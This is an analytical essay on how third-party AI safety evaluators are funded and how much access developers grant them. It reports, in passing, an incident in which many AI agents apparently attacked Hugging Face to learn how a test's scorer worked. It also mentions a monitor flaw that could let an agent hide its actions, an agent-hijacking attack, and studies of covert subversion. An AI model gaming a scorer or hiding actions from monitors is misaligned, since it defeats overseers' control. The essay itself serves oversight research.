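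Some funding is also undisclosed, which could make the mapping inaccurate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, lists only gifts of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) applies six levels of confidentiality, from public to tightly restricted, to information about funding as well as unreleased models. If the undisclosed money came from many small donors, funding is less concentrated than the mapping suggests, and if it came from the usual foundations, it is more concentrated. Undisclosed payments from developers can only make the mapping undercount evaluators with developer funding.

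### Philanthropists, developers, investors and governments

METR is the main example of an evaluator that depends on philanthropy. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from developers' staff who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current policy is an improvement, because the earlier limit would have let METR depend heavily on people whose salaries and shares came from the companies it was testing.

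METR is well funded despite its refusal. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, which raised about $38 million for joint work with RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because donors may spread their commitments over several years. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so $71 million comes to more than $1.4 million per person.

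This weakens the argument that evaluators have to charge developers because nobody else will pay, but does not refute it. METR is the best-known organisation in the field, and donors may be less generous to the others.

Anthropic directly funds the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. These sums are each company's own planned spending, not a fee from one to the other, so they do not show how much Accenture earns from the evaluations.

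Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out the conflict with the Forum's letter, which the signatories published the same day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal. The letter rules out other significant business with developers, and a partnership of this size seems significant under any reasonable definition.

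In Accenture's favour, it is far too large to need Anthropic's money to survive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. The evaluation deal is also not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

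The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was not protected by its size, though. Enron supplied only a small part of the firm's worldwide revenue but was a very important client to the Houston office that audited it. It therefore matters whether the people at Accenture who write the reports on Anthropic also answer to people who sell Claude. A published rule separating the two groups would help, as would a statement of how much Accenture earns from evaluating Anthropic and from selling Claude.

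Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It had already proposed this in its June policy framework, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*. Illinois, meanwhile, has written the older arrangement into law. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the state's SB 315 requires large developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance, so the company under audit chooses its auditor.

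Vals AI, a for-profit startup funded by investors, builds benchmarks of how well models do tasks in particular industries. CNBC reports that Vals grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors' money lets an evaluator turn down a bad contract, but the evaluator eventually has to earn their return from customers. If those customers are mainly developers, the evaluator will depend on developers again a few years later. An investor may also own shares in a developer that the startup ranks.

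Governments pay for their own institutes and also buy work from private evaluators. METR, for example, counts the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. Philanthropies also fund work to strengthen government evaluation. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, made five grants for this purpose in the first half of 2026. It says regulators have the authority to test frontier models but lack the means to do it well, and need outside experts even for their basic duties. A government evaluation may therefore depend partly on philanthropic money.

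### Dependence without a fee

A developer can also influence an evaluator it has never paid. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and "significant" free tokens.

By a rough calculation, such a gift could be worth about $1.4 million for each model tested. This assumes six runs at each of METR's 228 tasks, or 1,368 attempts, with each attempt using 100 million tokens (the larger budget in the British cyber exercise) at $10 per million tokens. Most of METR's tasks need far fewer tokens, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. But METR most needs to add long tasks, and their cost will rise as models become more capable.

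With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy its own tokens, but no donor could replace its free access to unreleased models.

Evaluators who hope for repeat work face similar pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that financial independence was only part of the problem, and asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Even an unpaid evaluator risks not being invited back.

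METR's founder, Barnes, has described how researchers can hold back criticism without being threatened. She wrote that she could not recall fear of financial penalties under a non-disparagement agreement ever affecting her decisions, but she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that developers would trust her with confidential information. She also thought that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms widely, and she named confidentiality agreements among the biggest causes. Because her motives are respectable, a rule against bribes or bonuses would not affect them.

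Evaluators and developers are also linked through their staff. METR wants people who understand how developers train models, and it competes for them with companies that can pay much more. Some evaluators will therefore have worked at a developer, and some will later take a job at one. Former employees may still hold shares, because AI companies usually make employees wait before selling, as Tech Policy Press points out. They lose money if a report damages their former employer. Apollo's ban on evaluating a company in which one has a financial interest removes this conflict, but not the one created by the prospect of a future job at a developer.

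These pressures do not necessarily make a model look safer. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening results to their advantage through the access they grant and the findings they feature in system cards. A company that wants customers and investors to believe its model is powerful may welcome a high score on a hacking test, at least until it triggers expensive safeguards. Readers who suspect influence can start by asking which result the developer would have preferred.

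*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* raises the broader objection that evaluators let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. Better funding would not answer this objection. Evaluators do need new models to evaluate, so they have some reason to prefer that development continue under supervision rather than stop. But many people with no stake in evaluation also prefer this, and their reasons need to be addressed separately.

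### Donors with shares in AI companies

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a post of November 28, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps the links that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum have to AI companies and charities. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

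One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight. Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds work in the field. He also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which depends on some of the same donors.

Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, in which staff imagine publishing the full details and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks most people would trust it less if the companies were BP and Shell and the donors were oil investors. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point because he objects to the structure and how the public perceives it, not to anyone's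 intentions.

Under its funding policy, METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, tries to mitigate conflicts of interest, and discloses any remaining ones in its reports. METR argues that independent funding lets it choose its research and keeps the work accurate.

The two sides are partly talking about different people. METR's rules exclude funding from developers and their employees, while Bak-Coleman's complaint, like that of the former White House adviser David Sacks, includes investors. The distinction matters because METR's rules do not cover two Anthropic investors with ties to supporters on its published list. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations some of METR's donors follow. Eric Schmidt, who invested in the same round, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which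 also supports METR.

These ties are a weaker influence than a fee. A donor whose shares would gain from a favorable report on Anthropic would influence a finding only if the donor cared about that gain and made the wish known, and the evaluator gave in. Bak-Coleman gives no example of this, and his map could not reveal one because it shows only who knows and funds whom. Many of these donors also fund evaluation because they fear what AI might do. A finding that a model is harmless might disappoint them more than one that hurts their investment, so their influence, if they have any, could make evaluators too alarmed.

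His argument about trust is stronger. Evaluators want the public to accept their word about systems that outsiders cannot inspect, and a reader who learns of the Anthropic connection from a critic will trust METR less than one who learned of it from METR. Naming the donors is a good start, and evaluators could also state in any report on a developer which of their large donors are known to own part of that developer.

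### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a hidden funder concerns mathematics, not a dangerous capability, but it shows the problems late disclosure can cause. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard original problems to which more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

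In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong complained that Epoch had not told many contributors about OpenAI's role. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, a leader at Epoch, said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors.

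For about a month, anyone who read that o3 had scored 25% was unlikely to know that OpenAI, which reported the score, had paid for the test and held most of the answers. This does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the result was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap does not prove misconduct either, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power on a somewhat different set of problems.

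Epoch promised to tell future contributors more clearly at the outset about funding and data access. It also published the terms of ownership and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model trained on the other solutions should do worse on these held-out problems, so comparing its scores on the two sets is a direct check for such training.

The check is coarse. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both the 250 shared problems and the 50 held-out ones, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points. The check could detect that a developer had trained its model heavily on the answers, but probably not that the model had learned a few of them.

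Epoch's current list of large donors might not have prevented the dispute either, because a commission is payment for work rather than a donation and may not appear on such a list. Readers needed to see OpenAI's involvement disclosed next to the score, and the mathematicians needed to know about it before they agreed to take part. Disclosure protects people much less when the funder can decide when it happens.

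### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

FrontierMath shows a conflict of interest but not its effect, because nobody can observe what Epoch would have done without OpenAI's money. The closest experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

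Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, and each plant chose and paid its own. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was higher than the going rate.
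- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. At those rates, roughly nine in ten of the plants that broke the limit were reported as compliant. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is not the pattern honest measurement errors would produce.

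Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so changing the terms of the job could improve the reports without replacing the auditors.

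The trial changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and who checked the work, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment. A historical comparison of bond ratings isolates the effect of payment somewhat better. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied the 1970s, when Moody's already charged the companies that issued bonds while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This was not an experiment, and other changes in those years may have contributed, but it is some evidence that payment affects findings.

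The size of the Gujarat effect should not be applied to AI. The auditors there competed on price in a market where false reports were normal, while organisations such as METR have built their reputations on candour and publish enough detail for critics to challenge their findings. The plants also benefited from low pollution readings, whereas an AI developer sometimes benefits from a high score.

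These checks would also be harder to apply to AI models. A large difference between two technicians' measurements of the same chimney suggests that somebody was careless or lied, but two honest evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol could have reported 11 hours and 270 hours. A repeat test would be informative only if the evaluator had fixed the scoring rules in advance and the developer had kept the same version of the model available, with the same safeguards removed.

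The lesson about auditors' terms of work does seem to apply to AI. Gujarat's auditors had qualifications, written methods and a regulator that read their reports, and most of them still passed plants that should have failed. When an AI developer chooses and pays its evaluator and faces no repeat test, the arrangement has all the main features of the system that failed in Gujarat. If the same pressures exist in AI, better method standards alone will not remove them.

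### A pooled fund, random assignment and public money

In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a pooled fund to pay AI assessors. Developers would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies whose capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, that meant roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. The fund, rather than the developer, would select and pay the assessors, who would rotate after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money.

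The amounts are realistic. One contribution of $50 million would be more than three times what METR received in 2024. But the formula is flawed because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing power, and rent is not capital spending. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model and owe little. It would be fairer to base the contribution on total spending on computing.

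Control of the fund is a more serious difficulty. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should convene the founding members and provide the first money. A pooled fund stops any one developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee, but if an evaluator found problems with all the developers, they could still object and let their contributions lapse. The PCAOB avoids this problem because US law requires listed companies and brokers to pay the fees that support it. A voluntary AI fund would at least need contributions committed for several years and a board without a developer majority.

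The proposal includes two of the changes made in Gujarat, to selection and payment, but not the repeat measurements. Adding them would be fairly cheap. If a second test costs as much as the original, repeating a random fifth of the evaluations adds 20% to the total cost.

Random assignment is harder in AI than in Gujarat because the field is small and many evaluators specialise. If only two can test a model's biological capabilities and one has a conflict of interest, only one is left to choose. Embedded evaluators also need time to learn a developer's internal systems, and frequent rotation would waste that knowledge. It may be more practical for a fund to choose the main evaluator for its skill and randomly select a second from everyone qualified, who would repeat part of the work. The main evaluator would then know that a randomly selected evaluator might check any result.

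When a government funds evaluations, the developer does not control the budget. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes between tests a government develops itself, tests it develops with contractors, and grants to third parties. Contracts and grants would let specialists such as SecureBio keep their own staff and salaries, which matters when government pay cannot compete with pay at AI companies.

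Governments have their own interests in AI. CAISI promised to advocate for US interests even in discussions of measurement, and a government that wants its own companies to beat foreign rivals may prefer reassuring results about the former and alarming ones about the latter. Governments can also cut evaluators' budgets. Founders Pledge made some of its grants because the institutions meant to use evaluations "can be dismantled". Funding from several governments would reduce both risks, and METR already receives some from Britain and the European Union.

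These remedies could be adopted without waiting for a new institution. Illinois already requires a yearly audit and makes the developer pay for it. Its legislature could keep both requirements but have someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

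## Who sets the scope, the access and the time

An auditor whom someone else chose and paid would still depend on the developer for the model, the records and the staff who understand both. The developer can therefore influence an evaluation by narrowing its scope, without changing the auditor's pay or requesting edits to the report.

### One model, two tests

In an invented case, a developer asks an outside team whether its new model could help criminals break into hospital networks, and the team brings 60 realistic tasks. The developer first gives the team one week of access, through the ordinary interface, to the version customers will use, with its safeguards on. The model refuses 45 tasks, tries but fails 12, and completes 3.

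The team may report that the public version completed 5% of the tasks in response to the requests the team had time to try. This gives some indication of what criminals could get from the model if they gave up after a week. It is nearly worthless as evidence of the model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete all 45 of the tasks it refused, or none of them. Its score without safeguards could be anywhere from 5% to 80%.

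The developer then supplies the same model with its safeguards off, opens its internal test records, and gives the team a month. The model completes 24 tasks in the first week. The team learns from the records that the developer's own staff got more out of the model with software that let it keep notes between steps, so the team builds something similar and the total rises to 39. The team may now report that the model can complete at least 65% of the tasks, with "at least" included because a better set-up might raise the score again. It still can't say how much of this ability a criminal could reach through the public version. Finding out would require going back to the first arrangement and spending much longer than a week looking for ways round the safeguards.

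Both reports would be accurate. But a developer that commissioned only the first could announce that independent experts had found a 5% success rate, and many readers would conclude that the model was bad at hacking.

Internal records matter even more when the question is how a model behaves. Suppose the team runs 3,000 test conversations and sees no attempt to deceive. A common rule of thumb (divide 3 by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence that the model tries to deceive people in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such conversations. If the developer's staff use the model a million times a month, there could still be about 1,000 attempts a month. A search of the company's logs might find them, but only the developer has access to those logs.

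### Model access, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) offer terms for these differences that separate access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator gets.

An evaluator's access to a model ranges from none before release to full access. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives a full view of the internals, including the activations (the model's internal signals as it runs), and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model.

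Deeper access can make a measurement more precise as well as more thorough. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an evaluator with black-box access needs about 100 attempts to estimate that rate to within 9 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each answer can often read the rate from a single attempt.

Information includes details of the training data, the developer's own test results and the design of its safeguards. Time before release ranges from none, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues then combine model access and information into three levels:

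- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for releases with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a step-change in capability, or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

They believe these levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, which is why AL1, the weakest, is labelled "best practice".

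Read literally, the last condition for AL3 would put most important dangerous-capability evaluations at that level, because developers run them largely to inform decisions about release. Few real evaluations have come close. ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had its final version, which puts that work at AL1. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio's four days with Astra fall in the same band. For o3, outside assessors received early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development) as well as the candidates for launch, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). That was an improvement on GPT-4, but seeing more versions of a model does not in itself give assessors deeper access to any of them.

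Other cases fit no single level. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and access to the chains of thought of its monitoring models. The two teams met weekly, and AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. AISI had far more than minimal information, but its model access was probably still black-box, because Charnock and colleagues count a version without safeguards as black-box if the evaluator can only query it. The same is true of the month-long test in the invented case. Evaluators describing their work would do better to report the three kinds of access separately than to claim a single level.

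Evaluators with too little time can report in good faith that an exploitable flaw is harmless. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. On further analysis, CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time.

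Developers do have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who sees a model's probabilities may be able to work out the size of its internal layers, which is a trade secret. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Someone also has to supervise visiting evaluators. Charnock and colleagues list remedies that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a staff member who coordinates the visit.

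They add that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This inference is weak because companies have mostly volunteered for brief black-box tests, which suggests only that the benefits of those tests outweigh their drawbacks.

### When developers call in outsiders

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described three roles that third parties play for its members. They can confirm a developer's work (for example, by rerunning its tests), test its claims with independent methods, or provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum calls the third role supplementation and accepts that it is less about evaluating safety claims.

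The developer decides which kinds of outside checking it needs, and when. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while one close to it might also benefit from independent methods. This seems a sensible way to allocate scarce evaluators, but it is partly circular, because a developer knows how far a model is from a threshold mainly from its own tests. If those tests miss a capability, the model looks safer than it is and gets less of the outside checking that might have caught the mistake.

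Anthropic interpreted the borderline result of its bioweapons trial of Claude Opus 4 cautiously, but a less careful company could have judged the model comfortably below the threshold and asked for very little outside testing. A fixed rule would be safer. For example, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power could be required to undergo an independent test, whatever the developer's own results.

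The Forum presents all this as a description of current practice and states that no prescribed standards exist. It also recommends that outsiders review a test's design early, while the developer can still change it. Neither point changes who judges what is "appropriate".

Evaluators usually have more freedom over method than over subject. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent laboratories' work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included long tasks without supervision, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. These subjects are important, but they all concern the model rather than whether OpenAI supervises its models properly.

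Apollo Research argues that this omission is serious because some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before outsiders can buy it. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo points out that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

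### Six days at OpenAI

After that attack, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood investigate on its premises. According to Mother Jones, they had only two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR's report of August 2026 counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds to read each item, with no time left for interviews or writing. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to other AI agents. They warned in the report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

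Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote more bluntly afterwards that the agents' output often lacked key details, or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

The investigators could have partly checked the machine reading by rereading a sample of the items. If they had reread 200 and found 10 misread, they could have put the error rate at 5%, give or take 3 points. That would be accurate enough for counting the agents that joined the attack, but not for a conclusion that depended on one crucial message, because at that rate about 3,500 items would have been misread and nobody would know which. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. A few missed messages could change a judgement about motive much more easily than a headcount.

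METR and Redwood had a better experience with a narrower question that summer. From July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher to probe the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some of the technical staff, though OpenAI accompanied them on site and its laptops stayed in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

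Two people were able to answer their question about a well-defined system in three weeks, while three people given six days to examine a sprawling incident had to delegate theirs. A developer could fairly cite this in favour of narrow scopes. But the evaluators examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so their findings describe a system that had changed before anyone outside read about it.

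### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI made its arrangements more formal on November 16, when it announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement includes common protocols on scope, on-site work, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The subjects and access differ for each assessor.

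| Assessor | Subject | Access to models | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Queries to selected models and training checkpoints | Relevant code and training data, transcripts with rewards, and behaviour that the monitors flagged |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Queries to checkpoints from that run | Transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
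| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought | Selected tests, many transcripts, and documents supporting OpenAI's safety case |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behaviour | The models' internal workings | Internal systems, which Goodfire describes only as "deep access" |

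Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

Goodfire appears to have the deepest model access on the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose, since it works by looking inside the model. The other three have rich information but can apparently only query the models, though several of those models are unfinished versions that outsiders have rarely seen.

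Apollo Research has the longest stated engagement. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out its plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not simply because the information is unfavourable.

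OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on testing, internal use and detection. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

**Transluce** has six weeks for its pilot assessment with OpenAI, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any assessor's terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's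 executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. If Apollo is right that the most serious risks arise during internal use, this restriction covers the results that outsiders most need. The board committee will still see those results, including any serious findings.

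**METR** has agreed on one assessment with OpenAI and may do a second. thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms, under which METR sets its own priorities within a single training run. According to a footnote, this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. The second assessment would cover OpenAI's monitors, as the summer exercise did, but METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on its scope.

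**Goodfire**'s arrangement is hard to call an evaluation. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The project may be the most useful of the four for improving the models, but it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to a check on OpenAI.

### Employee-like access

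In September, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. An OpenAI researcher can message colleagues freely, without a list of approved contacts. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

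This restriction matters because an evaluator often doesn't know which document to ask for until somebody mentions it. Von Arx similarly said that employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. An employee will probably mention less if the company has to know about the conversation. Three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI had dismissed all three over alleged mishandling of confidential information.

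thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For this purpose it is the most important gap in the agreements. An evaluator could find every model well behaved and still not know whether OpenAI would have stopped a dangerous one.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for the safety claims being assessed. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. According to ITPro, OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The programme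 may well satisfy that accord but still fall short of what Altman promised.

OpenAI's worry about secrets is reasonable. METR now also has a team inside Anthropic, and Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, so two of OpenAI's four assessors have close links to a direct rival. Full access to Slack would expose customers' data, personnel matters and unreleased research, most of it irrelevant to safety. These concerns justify keeping evaluators out of some channels, but they don't explain why evaluators can't see the channels where staff discuss monitoring failures, or why OpenAI should choose which employees they meet. Anthropic has agreed to give METR employee-like access despite having similar secrets to protect.

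The first public dispute began within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only part of the training of one model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer while the two sides were still negotiating. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused.

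Without that detail, outsiders can't tell who is being unreasonable, but they can tell that a narrow scope would let Apollo disprove OpenAI's claims, not confirm them. For example, one claim under assessment is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. Finding such an incentive in the run Apollo examines would disprove the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, because another run or an earlier stage of training could have created one.

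Researchers at Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo and warned that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A report without a verdict would still be informative if it named the records that Apollo needed and could not get. However, OpenAI or a hurried reader could misleadingly summarise it as "Apollo found no evidence of subversion".

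METR's assessment also concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, apparently the same run as the other team's. Two teams studying the same material can check each other's work, which is rare in this field. But the overlap also means that half the assessors OpenAI admitted may learn little about how it trained anything else.

Transluce has the most practical answer to disputes like Apollo's. It will publish its requests, which of them OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If every assessor did the same, readers could check OpenAI's claim that access will deepen from one engagement to the next.

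### Evaluators without an invitation

Anyone can test a model after its release and choose which question to study. But developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which red-teamers have to attempt. A developer that notices can close the account, which ends the research even without legal action. A researcher who depends on the same account for other work therefore has a reason to choose a question less likely to get it closed.

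The proposed remedy is a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue researchers (legal protection) or suspend their accounts (technical protection) if the researchers act in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Many speakers at the October 2024 workshop where Deb Raji described the lack of protection for auditors agreed that evaluators needed both kinds of protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

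The precedent is software security, where many companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay them for those they find. The field has settled rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop that AI has no equivalent and that his own procedure amounted to writing a paper and putting it online. If many companies have built a flawed AI model into their products, it isn't clear whom a researcher should warn first.

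Existing legal protections for security researchers don't fully cover dangerous-capability evaluation. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on security research law, said that they need to explicitly cover AI risks other than security, such as discrimination and harmful outputs. Stealing data from a chatbot to expose a weakness is recognisably security research, but coaxing it into explaining how to culture a virus may not be, although that result could matter far more.

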